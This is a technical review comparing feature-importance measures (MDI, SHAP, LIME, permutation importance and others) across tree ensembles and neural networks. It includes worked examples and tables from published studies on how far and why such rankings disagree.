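Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, made the conversion more practical with an algorithm called RENTT, which builds only the branches that rows in the dataset reach. For California Housing, a table of house values with eight features, a network with 12 hidden units became a tree with 159 nodes. A network with 96 hidden units, trained on a larger forestry dataset, became one with 7.6 million. Extrapolating from their tests, they estimate that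 converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. The conversion is exact only if each unit's activation function is made of linear pieces, and a new row may need a branch that the algorithm left out.

They calculate importance from the leaves. If region $m$ has intercept $b_m$ and coefficients $d_{mj}$, then

$$f(x) = b_m + \sum_j d_{mj}\,x_j$$

They call $d_{mj}$ the feature's effect and $d_{mj}\,x_j$ its contribution. To get the global contribution, they average the size of the contributions within each region, then average over the regions, and add a sign to show the overall direction.

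The coefficient $d_{mj}$ is the gradient at that row, so the local contribution is the gradient multiplied by the input, the same quantity as in LRP. An analyst can compute this contribution without building the tree.

### How the scores compare

Monke and colleagues treat these scores as "ground truth" for judging other methods. The two global methods they judge are Shapley effects, which measure how much the predictions depend on each feature, and SAGE, which measures how much each feature contributes to predictive power. They measure agreement between the rankings with the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

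On the linear function $4x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, all three rankings matched, with an alpha of 1.0. On California Housing, RENTT's alpha was 0.20 with Shapley effects and 0.11 with SAGE, although the alpha between those two methods was 0.98.

These values depend on how one treats the signs. The published alphas are based on ranking RENTT's scores from most positive to most negative, so longitude comes last in California Housing, although its contribution of −0.66 is the largest in absolute value. The last column below instead uses RENTT's published scores ranked by absolute value. The Shapley effects keep their signs, because a negative Shapley effect doesn't indicate direction.

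| Dataset | Features | Alpha with Shapley effects, as published | Alpha with contributions ranked by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes progression | 10 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 8 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Car evaluation | 6 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

For SAGE, the California Housing value rises from 0.11 to 0.44. The signs therefore account for most of the near-absence of agreement on car evaluation and much of the near-perfect agreement on diabetes diagnosis.

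The local scores differed far more in size. Monke and colleagues divided the typical difference between two methods by the average size of their scores. RENTT differed from LIME, SHAP and a related method by 153% to 549% on the regression tasks, and by as much as 10,379% on the classification tasks. Different units may explain some of this, because RENTT leaves out the final step that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. For example, the buying price of a car has a contribution of 6.43, which can't be a change in probability.

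They also applied LIME and SHAP to both the network and its tree, and often got different scores. They conclude that these methods depend on how a model is implemented. But LIME and SHAP use only predictions, so two models that always make the same predictions should get the same scores, apart from sampling noise. The scores more likely differ because the artificial points LIME and SHAP generate sometimes fall in regions whose branches RENTT left out, where the tree no longer matches the network.

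### Is this the ground truth?

The tree shows what the network computes for the rows it covers, but not which definition of importance is right. In the linear example, Monke and colleagues object that the Shapley methods overstate the importance of $x_1$ relative to $x_2$, because its Shapley effect is about 17 times as large instead of 4 times. But when features are independent and have equal spread, a feature with a coefficient four times as large accounts for 16 times as much variance. Scornet's result for additive models implies the same ratio for MDI. Squared units also help explain why the Shapley scores in the regression tasks are so much smaller than RENTT's.

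The intercept causes another part of the gap. SHAP measures contributions from the average prediction, while RENTT measures them from a point where all features are zero. For the function $|x|$, the two sets of scores differ by a constant 0.5. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that this offset accounts for most of the differences on their simple functions, but they kept it because they regard the intercept as part of each method. They also accept that importance has several meanings and that a comparison can favour the meaning its authors prefer.

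The zero point can even determine the ranking. Suppose a network predicts prices as 3 × floor area − 4 × distance from the centre, with both features scaled from 0 to 1 and averages of 0.9 and 0.1. The average contributions are 2.7 for floor area and 0.4 for distance, in absolute size. If the data recorded closeness (1 minus distance) instead of distance, the same predictions would give location an average contribution of 3.6 and rank it first, while the SHAP values would not change.

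The scores also depend on how contributions are averaged. In the tree for the ten-row rule, A contributes −1 in the region A > B, B contributes −1 in the region B > A, and all other contributions are zero. RENTT weights every region equally, so both features score 1/3. Averaging over rows instead gives A 0.1 and B 0.4, because one row lies in the region A > B and four lie in the region B > A. Permutation importance ranks A first, with 0.50 against 0.32 for B. For the second network, which is flat around every possible row, RENTT scores both A and B at zero, and the intercepts account for every prediction.

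## Do the measures agree when applied to the same tree ensemble?

Different importance measures applied to the same tree ensemble often pick similar sets of top features but rank them differently. Because the model is the same, the differences can only come from what the measures calculate and from errors in estimating it. MDI and SHAP can rank features differently even in a two-feature tree with no estimation error, although MDI scores are Shapley values in one special kind of forest.

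### Gain can fall when a feature matters more

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) calls a measure consistent if a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on that feature more. It uses two small trees to show that gain, the impurity reduction that MDI adds up, is inconsistent. Both trees predict a risk score from two symptoms. Model B is model A with 10 points added whenever the patient has a cough.

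| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 90 |

Each combination holds a quarter of the rows, and both models predict perfectly. Model A splits on fever first, which lowers the variance from 1,200 to 800. The split on cough below it removes the remaining 800. In model B, cough is the better first split because it lowers the variance from 1,425 to 800. The split on fever then removes the remaining 800.

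| Score | Fever, model A | Cough, model A | Fever, model B | Cough, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (variance removed) | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Cough matters more in model B, but its gain falls from 800 to 625, and fever now ranks first. Permutation importance and SHAP both give cough a higher score and leave fever's unchanged. As in the ten-row table, gain credits the interaction to the feature that the tree splits on second.

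The fall in cough's gain depends partly on how a tie is broken in model A. Fever and cough are equally good first splits there, and cough's gain would have been 400 if the tree had split on cough first. The ranking in model B doesn't depend on a tie, since cough is clearly the better first split but still has a lower gain than fever.

Lundberg and colleagues also took the 60-point difference between model A's average prediction and its prediction for a patient with both symptoms, and asked 34 people to divide it between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also how SHAP divides it. This is some evidence that SHAP matches intuition in a simple case, but it doesn't show which measure is best for finding predictive features.

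### When impurity scores are Shapley values

*From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* proves that MDI can equal a Shapley value, and Shapley values are consistent. This doesn't contradict the fever example, because the proof relies on the same assumptions as the formula of Louppe and colleagues, including totally randomised trees, in which each split feature is chosen at random.

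If half of the trees for the fever example start with each feature, the gains average out as follows.

| Average gain | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 600 |
| Model B | 600 | 825 |

Cough's score now rises, and cough ranks first in model B. The inconsistency therefore comes from selecting the best split, which ordinary forests do whenever they compare several features at a node.

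The paper illustrates this with two binary features and two targets. $X_1$ carries more information about the first target than about the second, both alone (0.091 bits against 0.002) and once $X_2$ is known (0.269 against 0.243). But if the forest compares both features at every node, $X_1$ has an importance of 0.091 for the first target and 0.243 for the second, because the trees split on it first for one target and second for the other. With random splits, the scores are 0.180 and 0.123, in the right order.

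Even in totally randomised trees, where MDI and SHAP values are both Shapley values, MDI divides up the information that the features carry about the target, while SHAP divides up a prediction. In model B, cough scores 1.38 times as high as fever by average gain and 1.25 times as high by mean absolute SHAP value. The closest post-hoc counterpart of MDI is SAGE, which divides the reduction in a model's loss among the features. SAGE and MDI from totally randomised trees estimate the same quantities if the loss is log loss, the model is the best possible classifier, and SAGE fills in missing features with plausible values.

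In practice, the two can stay close even when these conditions fail. On the calculator-display problem described earlier, MDI and SAGE gave very similar scores for forests of 1,000 trees, both with random splits and with more candidate features per node. As the number of candidate features grew, importance shifted towards the same two segments under both measures. Mean absolute SHAP values shifted similarly, so masking had apparently changed the forest itself and not just its impurity scores. Only ten of the 128 possible on/off patterns are digits. Forests that classify all ten correctly can still make different predictions for the other patterns, and the implementations of SAGE and SHAP can use those predictions too.

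The paper also defines a local MDI, which adds up the changes in impurity along one row's path through each tree. Averaging local MDI over the training rows gives ordinary MDI. The table shows how well local MDI agreed with TreeSHAP within single rows, using forests of 1,000 totally randomised trees.

| Dataset | Features | Average Spearman correlation | Rows with a correlation of at least 0.75 |
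|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator digits, all ten patterns | 7 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Calculator digits, 200 sampled rows | 7 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.89 | 99.6% |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.88 | 92% |
| Wine | 13 | 0.85 | 82% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.84 | 84% |

TreeSHAP and local MDI agreed closely on average, but their scores were nearly unrelated for a small share of rows, possibly because TreeSHAP explained only the predicted class, while local MDI covers all classes. In theory, agreement should be best for totally randomised trees, but the average correlation on the handwritten digits stayed high when the trees chose among more features.

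### Tests with known rules

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) tested importance scores on 24 synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 rows and two features. In half of the datasets, the target depends on both features through an exclusive-or rule, and in the other half it depends only on $X_1$. Each half combines four levels of correlation between the features with three levels of noise. They limited the trees to a depth of 2.

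The next table gives the impurity scores for the noise-free datasets in which only $X_1$ matters. The single trees and the forests all had 100% accuracy.

| Correlation | Single tree, $X_1$ | Single tree, $X_2$ | Forest, $X_1$ | Forest, $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

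At a correlation of 1, the two features are interchangeable, so the forest divides the importance between them. The score of 0.16 at a correlation of 0 is more surprising, since $X_2$ is then irrelevant. It may come from how libraries average the scores. With two features, scikit-learn considers one random feature per node by default. At a depth of 2, about one tree in eight would then split only on $X_2$. Scikit-learn scales each tree's scores to add up to one before averaging, so such a tree would give $X_2$ full importance even though its splits removed almost no impurity.

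Ayad and colleagues then explained the single trees with LIME, a second local surrogate method, three versions of SHAP, and tree interpreter. Tree interpreter follows a row down a tree and credits each change in the node average to the feature the node splits on. Both surrogate methods gave too much importance to $X_2$ when only $X_1$ mattered, although noise and correlation affected them least. Tree interpreter was the most sensitive to noise. The SHAP versions agreed closely with each other but tended to favour $X_1$ when both features mattered equally. On average, no method matched the scores the rules implied.

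Some of these errors come from the trees. At the highest noise level, Ayad and colleagues flipped each label with probability one half, which made the labels random. In one of those datasets, the rule used only $X_1$, but the tree gave all of its impurity importance to $X_2$. An explanation that attributes the tree's predictions to $X_2$ is correct about the tree but counts as wrong against the rule.

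They also compared each method's top ten features for random forests trained on four real datasets. Some of the agreement is unavoidable because the datasets have so few features.

| Dataset | Features | Average overlap of two random top tens | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 11 | 9.1 | 9 or 10 |
| Heart diagnosis | 13 | 7.7 | 10 for the SHAP versions and tree interpreter |
| German credit | 23 | 4.3 | 10 among the SHAP versions, 6 between LIME and SHAP |
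| Cervical cancer | 35 | 2.9 | 10 between TreeSHAP and kernel SHAP |

With 11 features, any two top-ten lists share at least nine, so the 90% overlap in the income data is no evidence of agreement. The six-feature overlap between LIME and SHAP in the credit data is only modestly better than chance. The cervical cancer result is much stronger, but it compares two ways of calculating nearly the same quantity.

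### The disagreement problem

*Comparison of feature importance measures as explanations for classification models* (Saarela and Jauhiainen, 2021) is an early study that compared a forest's Gini importance with LIME, using data on breast cancer and running injuries. It applied LIME to the four patients or runners for whom the model was most confidently right or wrong. For most of them, LIME picked out features that were not among the top features by Gini importance. Four extreme cases can't show whether LIME's overall ranking would differ, since a forest may treat unusual cases differently from typical ones.

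Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) coined the term "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who all used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees mostly looked at the top five to ten features. Of the 25, 84% counted different top features as disagreement, 76% counted opposite signs, and 72% counted a different order among the top features. All but one thought the sizes of scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

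Krishna and colleagues used these answers to define six measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that two rankings share, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that also have the same position. For the two house-price rankings in the first section, rank agreement at k = 3 is 0 because no feature has the same rank in both.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" reports that six explanation methods often disagreed when tested on four datasets and several types of model, including tree-based models and neural networks. In a follow-up survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses described either an arbitrary rule for choosing between explanations, such as using a favourite method, or no way of choosing. The study covers explanations of single predictions, so it doesn't measure how often mean decrease in impurity (MDI)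 disagrees with a global post-hoc ranking.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds to such disagreement by adding agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective. This could make explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree on a misleading ranking. *Controlled Experiments on Dark-Matter Halo Structure and Galaxy Morphology I* (2026) uses random forests to study galaxy sizes. It instead computes MDI, two versions of permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP values side by side, and treats them as different notions of importance.

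Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, extended the comparison to global rankings. They explained a random forest that predicts whether roads will freeze and three logistic regressions that predict severe weather. On average, two methods shared six of their top ten features but agreed on the rank of only two or three, even though ranks that differed by one counted as the same. The methods agreed more on the top ten for the random forest than for the logistic regressions.

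In the road forest, tree interpreter agreed most closely with Gini importance (rank agreement 0.7), because its contributions are the quantities $f_j(x)$ in the covariance formula for MDI given earlier. The two scores still differ because Flora and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the contributions. Since the two measures share a source, their agreement is weak evidence that either ranking is right.

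Across all four models, LIME, SHAP and tree interpreter agreed more with each other than with measures based on the model's performance, such as permutation importance. Curves of feature effects, including ALE curves, agreed more closely than rankings did, except where data were sparse. Flora and colleagues recommend paying less attention to exact ranks and suggest taking the median rank across several methods. The median is less sensitive to one bad method, but it is hard to interpret when the methods measure different things.

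### Top features and the tail

A single correlation may not show where two rankings disagree. Suppose two measures rank 50 features and choose the same top ten. They could agree on the order of those ten and rank the other 40 at random, or order the top ten at random and agree on the other 40.

| Where the two rankings agree | Average Spearman correlation | Top-10 features in common | Top-10 features with the same rank, on average |
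|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the top 10 | 0.49 | 10 | 10 |
| Order of the bottom 40 | 0.99 | 10 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation between two importance measures can be low if they rank the top ten features identically but order the rest differently, although an analyst who uses only the top ten would see no difference. If the measures differ only in how they order the top few features, the correlation can be nearly perfect, but they would probably each rank a different feature first.

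Measures often disagree about the order of the least important features because many features have scores close to zero. *A global machine learning framework for classifying national CO2 emission levels* (2026) computed permutation importance for a random forest and an XGBoost model with eight features. Five of the eight scored close to zero in both models, so small errors could easily change their order.

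The tail may also explain a result in Ay Gul (2026), *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*. Ay Gul trained three tree ensembles and a single tree to recognise nine gaze directions from 81,481 0.1-second windows of electrical recordings of eye movements. Spearman's correlation between the SHAP and LIME rankings of 31 features was high for the ensembles but low for the single tree.

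| Model | SHAP–LIME correlation | Largest reported loss of macro-F1 from shuffling one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0 |
| CatBoost | 0.81 | 0.0008 |
| XGBoost | 0.72 | 0.0015 |
| Single tree | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Ay Gul suggests that explanations of the single tree are less stable. Another likely reason is that one tree can classify these data with few features. The unused features would have SHAP values of zero and small LIME coefficients from sampling noise, so their order would be arbitrary. LIME's ranking also came from selected windows that the model classified correctly, so it may not represent the whole dataset.

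Permutation importance produced almost no ranking of the ensembles' features. Many of the features, such as the mean, median and quartiles of the same signal, carry nearly the same information, and the average horizontal and vertical signals alone were enough for perfect classification. Shuffling one feature therefore rarely changed the predicted direction. Macro-F1, which averages performance over the nine classes, does not reflect smaller changes in the predicted scores, but SHAP measures them and can still rank the features.

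*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports much weaker agreement for a stacked model, which combines the predictions of several others. With 12 features, the Spearman correlations were −0.46 between SHAP and permutation importance, 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, and 0.15 between permutation importance and LIME. None was statistically significant, since with so few features a correlation has to be above 0.58 or below −0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. One feature was first in one ranking and last in another, which alone lowers the Spearman correlation between those rankings by 0.42. The study is therefore weak evidence for either agreement or disagreement. The stacked model may also include models that aren't tree-based.

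Researchers can reduce the influence of the tail by leaving out unused features, as Segura Abá, Izquierdo and colleagues (2026) do in *Predictive models of the genetic bases underlying budding yeast fitness*. They trained forests to predict yeast growth in 35 environments from up to 118,382 genetic variants, and compared Gini importance with mean absolute SHAP values only for variants with non-zero scores under both. But for the forests trained on all variants, they averaged Gini importance over 20 training runs and took SHAP values from the single best run. Some of the difference between those rankings could therefore come from differences between the trained forests rather than between the measures.

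### How much disagreement is noise?

Even one measure gives different rankings when the training data or the random seed changes, so two measures can't be expected to agree perfectly. *Acoustic Features of Sustained Phonation for Schizophrenia Classification* (2026) ranked 50 features of speech recordings by Gini importance in each fold of a cross-validation. The rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.82, but the top-15 sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, or about 11 shared features out of 15.

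The top 15 may have changed because there was no large gap in importance at the cutoff, so a small change in scores could move a feature in or out. Features ranked sixth to fifteenth had about 2.9% of the total importance each, and the remaining 35 had about 1.3% each.

Strong correlation between features makes their order even less reliable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across 50 retrained models on the breast cancer data. The features "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which describe the largest cell nuclei in a sample, have a correlation of 0.98 and swapped order in 48% of comparisons. Two other pairs, each with a correlation of 0.99, swapped in 36% and 28%. If MDI and SHAP disagree about the first pair in one model, this is little evidence of a systematic difference between the measures, because SHAP alone reverses that order between retrained models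 about half the time.

Some measures are also noisier than others. Liang and colleagues refitted random forests to the same data with different random sampling and counted how many distinct features each measure ranked near the top across the fits. Local MDI+ selected fewer distinct features than the competing methods on both regression and classification datasets, so its disagreements with other measures are less likely to come from the randomness of one training run.

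## Do forests and neural networks rank the same features highest?

Forests and neural networks trained on the same table usually share some of their top features, but rarely all of them or in the same order. Published rank correlations between tree ensembles and networks range from about −0.1 to more than 0.8. This spread reflects real differences between the models, but also the number of unimportant features, the noise in training and the choice of measure.

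No published study appears to compare a random forest's MDI with an ordinary network's permutation importance, ALE or LIME scores. The closest studies use a single tree instead of a forest, use another forest score instead of MDI, or apply SHAP to both models.

### Studies that change the model and the measure together

Harris and Grzes compared forests with networks that had one hidden layer. Their forest score is how often the trees split on each feature along the path a row takes through every tree. It is a kind of local split count, since every split counts equally, however much impurity it removes. For the networks, they used gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. For each of 100 random rows from each dataset, they trained the models on all the other rows and then explained that row. They averaged the correlations between the resulting rankings.

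In simulated tables where the class depended on two features, every measure ranked those two highest. When the classes were random, the network's scores were nearly equal for all features in the tables with 6 and 12 features, while the forest's scores were higher for some features than for others. Harris and Grzes point out that a tree has to split on some feature, so a tiny chance advantage can turn into a large score. A forest and a network can therefore rank features differently even when those features are useful to neither.

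On real data, the agreement varied a lot.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, network | Agreement between forest and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 170 | 66 | 91% | 85% | Little overall, better among the top five |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 8 | 55% | 56% | Most ranks agree |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 20 | 68% | 73% | High for gradients, poor for relevance propagation |
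| White wine | 4,898 | 12 | 71% | 59% | Same two main features, less clearly for relevance propagation |
| Phishing websites | 1,353 | 10 | 89% | 87% | Strong, even for relevance propagation |

On the wine data, both models relied on the same two main features, even though the forest was 12 percentage points more accurate. On the retinopathy data, the network's ranking depended on the measure used. Gradients gave a ranking close to the forest's, but relevance propagation missed two of the three features that all the other measures ranked highest. Anyone who had used only relevance propagation would probably have concluded that the network worked differently from the forest.

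Harris and Grzes suggest that most of the 66 features in the glaucoma data had such small scores that their order was effectively random. Agreement was much better when they correlated only each method's top five features. Their suggestion is plausible, but the evidence is weak because a correlation over five features can easily be high by chance. The 100 explanations are also far from independent, since any two of the models share nearly all their training rows.

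The network's rankings agreed most closely with those from conditional inference forests, which are split without favouring features with many values. Ordinary forests' bias toward such features may therefore explain some of their disagreement with the network.

Horel and colleagues compared their gradient score with the impurity importance of a single tree of depth 4, using the credit card data with 23 features. The tree's three main features were the latest repayment status, the credit limit and the amount of an earlier payment. Both gradients and LIME placed all three in the network's top five. Three random features would all land in a given top five less than 1% of the time, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. It covers only the strongest features, though, because a tree of depth 4 has at most 15 splits and so gives at least eight of the 23 features a score of zero. A logistic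 regression gave similar top features too, so the agreement may be due more to the data than to anything about trees and networks. Almost any reasonable model will use a feature that predicts the outcome much better than the rest.

Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2025), in *Does the Model Say What the Data Says?*, used a tree of depth 5 and a network with three hidden layers. They compared the tree's impurity importance and the network's SHAP scores with a third ranking that needs no model. It orders the features by the gap between the averages of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. They published the correlation of each model's ranking with this baseline, but not the correlation between the two models. The published values still limit what it can be. If the two rankings have correlations of $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the baseline, their correlation with each other must lie within

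$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

| Dataset | Features | Tree and baseline | Network and baseline | Possible values for tree and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 7 | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.22 to 1.00 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 8 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.53 to 0.92 |

The tree and the network must agree fairly well on the diabetes data, but the Titanic correlations provide almost no information about their agreement. All three rankings had the same main predictors in each dataset: sex and passenger class for the Titanic, and blood glucose and body mass index for diabetes.

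*A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (2024) compares XGBoost's built-in ranking of the features in a US census table with the attention weights of a sparse network, and with rankings from permutation importance, LIME and SHAP. This comparison also changes both the model and the importance measure, so a difference in rankings could come from either.

### Permutation importance on simulated data

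Using the same importance measure for both kinds of model removes one source of disagreement. In *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) computed permutation importance for XGBoost, random forests and feed-forward networks on simulated tables with 50,000 or 500,000 rows. One of the larger tables had 50 features. Thirty of them affected the target, in three groups of ten that accounted for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total importance.

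All three models picked out the 30 relevant features. XGBoost and the networks also gave them similar scores and ranks, while the forests gave the weaker features too little importance. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because trees split on the strongest features first, so weak ones appear only deep in the tree, and the forests they tuned may not have been deep enough. When features within a block had correlations of 0.5, the networks gave some irrelevant features a small score, but the results otherwise hardly changed.

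These are favourable conditions, with many rows, only numerical features and moderate correlations. Even so, the forest's ranking differed from those of the boosted trees and the network, which were similar. Zhu and Apley's ALE scores ranked the features identically for a network, boosted trees and a forest in their four-feature simulation.

SHAP can also show whether models treat the same rows alike. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) compares a decision tree, an XGBoost model and a neural network trained on simulated data with three classes. The rows' SHAP values formed the same four main clusters for each model, although the decision tree's values also split into many small clusters, each belonging to one leaf. The models apparently found the same broad groups of rows, but this doesn't establish that they would rank the features identically.

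### SHAP on freight data

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, measured agreement between models and stability within each model. They used 5,964 shipments of medicines and other health supplies to predict whether a shipment went by air or by truck or ship. Of the 47 features, four were numerical and 43 were yes-or-no indicators for the destination country and the type of product.

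Balfaqih and Arief trained a logistic regression, three networks, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, and explained all six with the same version of kernel SHAP. The two tree ensembles classified about 87% of new shipments correctly, and the other models between 83% and 85%. To compare the models, they averaged each one's scores over 20 retrainings.

| | Lowest pair | Average | Highest pair |
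|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation, all 47 features | 0.83 | – | 0.98 |
| Jaccard index, top five features | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

A Jaccard index of 0.44 corresponds to about three shared features out of five. Two random top fives from 47 features would have an average index of 0.06, so the models agreed far more than they would by chance. But two models with a correlation above 0.8 could still share as few as one of their top five features. The figures cover all 15 pairs of models, including pairs of networks and pairs with the logistic regression, so they don't directly measure agreement between trees and networks.

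Like the two tree ensembles, the largest network, which had three hidden layers of 64 units, relied mostly on quantity, unit price, weight and value. The two smaller networks and the logistic regression gave much of the importance to destinations, especially Nigeria and Zambia. A researcher who had trained only a small network might have attributed this difference from the tree ensembles to neural networks in general.

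The baseline network's top features also changed more between training runs than those of the boosted model or the forest. Its top-five sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.38 between retrainings, compared with 0.80 for the boosted model and 0.76 for the forest. This network seems to be the smallest one, which had only two hidden units and sometimes trained poorly, so its instability may not be typical.

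Balfaqih and Arief then checked whether the explanations identified features the models used. They replaced each model's five highest-ranked features with their average values and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

| Features replaced | Change, replaced by averages | Change, replaced by random values from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 19.3 points |
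| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.9 points |
| Five random features | 4.7 points | 5.9 points |

The random values matter because an average turns a yes-or-no indicator into a fraction that no real shipment has. Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the models' top features differ because the models really do rely on different features. The test doesn't quite prove this, because most of the 47 features hardly affect the predictions, and a list with only two or three of the right features would also easily beat five random ones. Deleting each model's top five from the other model would be more informative. If the two models really rely on different features, each model's predictions should change more when its own top five are deleted than when the other's are.

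They also explained a single shipment of test kits to Nigeria. All six models predicted air freight, and the destination had the largest positive SHAP contribution in each. For most of the models, SHAP gave the quantity a positive contribution but LIME gave it a negative coefficient. These results are compatible, because SHAP compares the shipment's quantity with those of background shipments, while this version of LIME estimates the slope near the actual quantity. A forest's SHAP values and a network's LIME coefficients could therefore have opposite signs even if the two models worked in the same way.

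### Low correlations in face recognition

Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues (2026), in *On Pairwise Quantile Regression*, found much less agreement. They used properties such as age, image quality and hair colour to predict the similarity scores that a face recognition system gives to pairs of photos. Their models predict quantiles of the score rather than its average. The 5% quantile, for example, is the score that 5% of comparable pairs fall below. The extremes matter because the system might wrongly reject two photos of the same person if their score is low, or wrongly match photos of different people if their score is high.

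They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value for a network and two kinds of boosted trees.

| Photo pairs | Network and boosted trees | The two boosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.58 to 0.83 |
| Different people | 0.21 to 0.36 | 0.72 to 0.84 |

Despite these low Spearman correlations, all three models ranked the age difference and the combined image quality near the top for photos of the same person. At the 5% quantile, the network lowered the loss by 37% relative to a constant prediction, while the boosted models lowered it by 30% and 31%. So the network may have learned relationships that the trees missed, which would explain some of the difference in rankings.

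### Different architectures on detector noise

Neural networks of different designs can rank features differently from each other as well as from tree ensembles. In *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Multiclass Classification of LIGO Gravitational Wave Glitches*, Manoharan and Cleaver (2026) trained XGBoost and nine neural networks to sort short bursts of detector noise into 24 classes, using nine features such as duration and peak frequency. They compared each network's feature ranking with XGBoost's separately for every class and reported the median Spearman correlation.

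| Network | Median correlation with XGBoost |
|---|---|
| NODE | 0.72 |
| Plain feed-forward network | 0.66 |
| TabTransformer | 0.43 |
| AutoInt | 0.37 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.36 |
| GATE | 0.35 |
| GANDALF | 0.32 |
| TabNet | −0.10 |
| DANet | −0.13 |

The plain network agreed with XGBoost fairly well. Its median correlation over many classes was 0.66, which two random orderings of nine features reach only about 3% of the time. NODE's closer match makes sense, because it is an ensemble of decision trees that gradient descent can train. TabNet and DANet select different features for different rows, and Manoharan and Cleaver suggest that a global ranking doesn't capture this well. DANet was still the strongest network, so a low correlation with XGBoost doesn't mean a model is bad.

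Manoharan and Cleaver used different importance measures for the two kinds of model, TreeSHAP for XGBoost and integrated gradients for the networks. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the row being explained, then multiply that average by the difference between the two. The five networks from TabTransformer to GANDALF in the table had correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 with each other, well above their correlations with XGBoost. Some of that gap could come from the difference in measures, but the measures can't easily explain why the networks differ so much in their agreement with XGBoost, since all nine used integrated gradients.

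### How unimportant features change the correlation

The freight and face recognition studies both used SHAP, yet their correlations hardly overlap. One likely reason is that their tables contain different kinds of unimportant features.

Suppose two models agree on which 16 of 48 features matter most, which 16 matter somewhat and which 16 hardly matter, but order the features within each group at random. The Spearman correlation between their rankings averages 0.89, because each feature is in the same third of both. But their top fives share only 1.6 features on average, a Jaccard index of about 0.2.

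The freight data come close to this situation. Fourteen of the 38 countries had fewer than 20 shipments each, so their indicators could hardly affect any model's overall scores. Every model ranks such features near the bottom, which alone raises the correlation.

The face recognition data have a different problem: many of the features overlap. Therezien and colleagues list about 70 properties of each photo, including two age estimates, two indicators for sunglasses, two face detection scores and several overlapping descriptions of beards. For each pair of photos, they gave the models the sum and the difference of each property, about 140 features. A model can use either of two overlapping features, so their ranking is partly arbitrary, which lowers the correlation between the models' rankings. The agreement on age difference and image quality would hardly affect a correlation over 140 features.

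### How much comes from retraining

The noise from retraining limits how well a forest and a network can agree. If retrained copies of model A have an average correlation of $r_A$ with each other, and copies of model B have $r_B$, then a single run of A and a single run of B will have a correlation of roughly

$$r_{AB} \times \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

where $r_{AB}$ is the correlation after averaging each model's scores over many runs. Suppose a forest's copies correlate at 0.8 and a network's at 0.5. Even if their averaged rankings are identical, two single runs will have a correlation of only about 0.63.

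In the freight study, single runs of the same tree ensemble had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 with each other, lower than the correlation between any two different models after averaging across runs. Averaging removes much of the noise from retraining, so most of the remaining disagreement about the top five features probably reflects lasting differences between the models.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain the face recognition results either. The two boosted models' rankings had a correlation of 0.83 at the 5% quantile, so neither can be very noisy. If the network's true ranking were the same as theirs, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that rankings from retrained copies of the network had a correlation below 0.1 with each other. Rankings that unstable are unlikely with more than 100,000 photo pairs. Using slightly different versions of SHAP for trees and networks could also have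 contributed to the gap.

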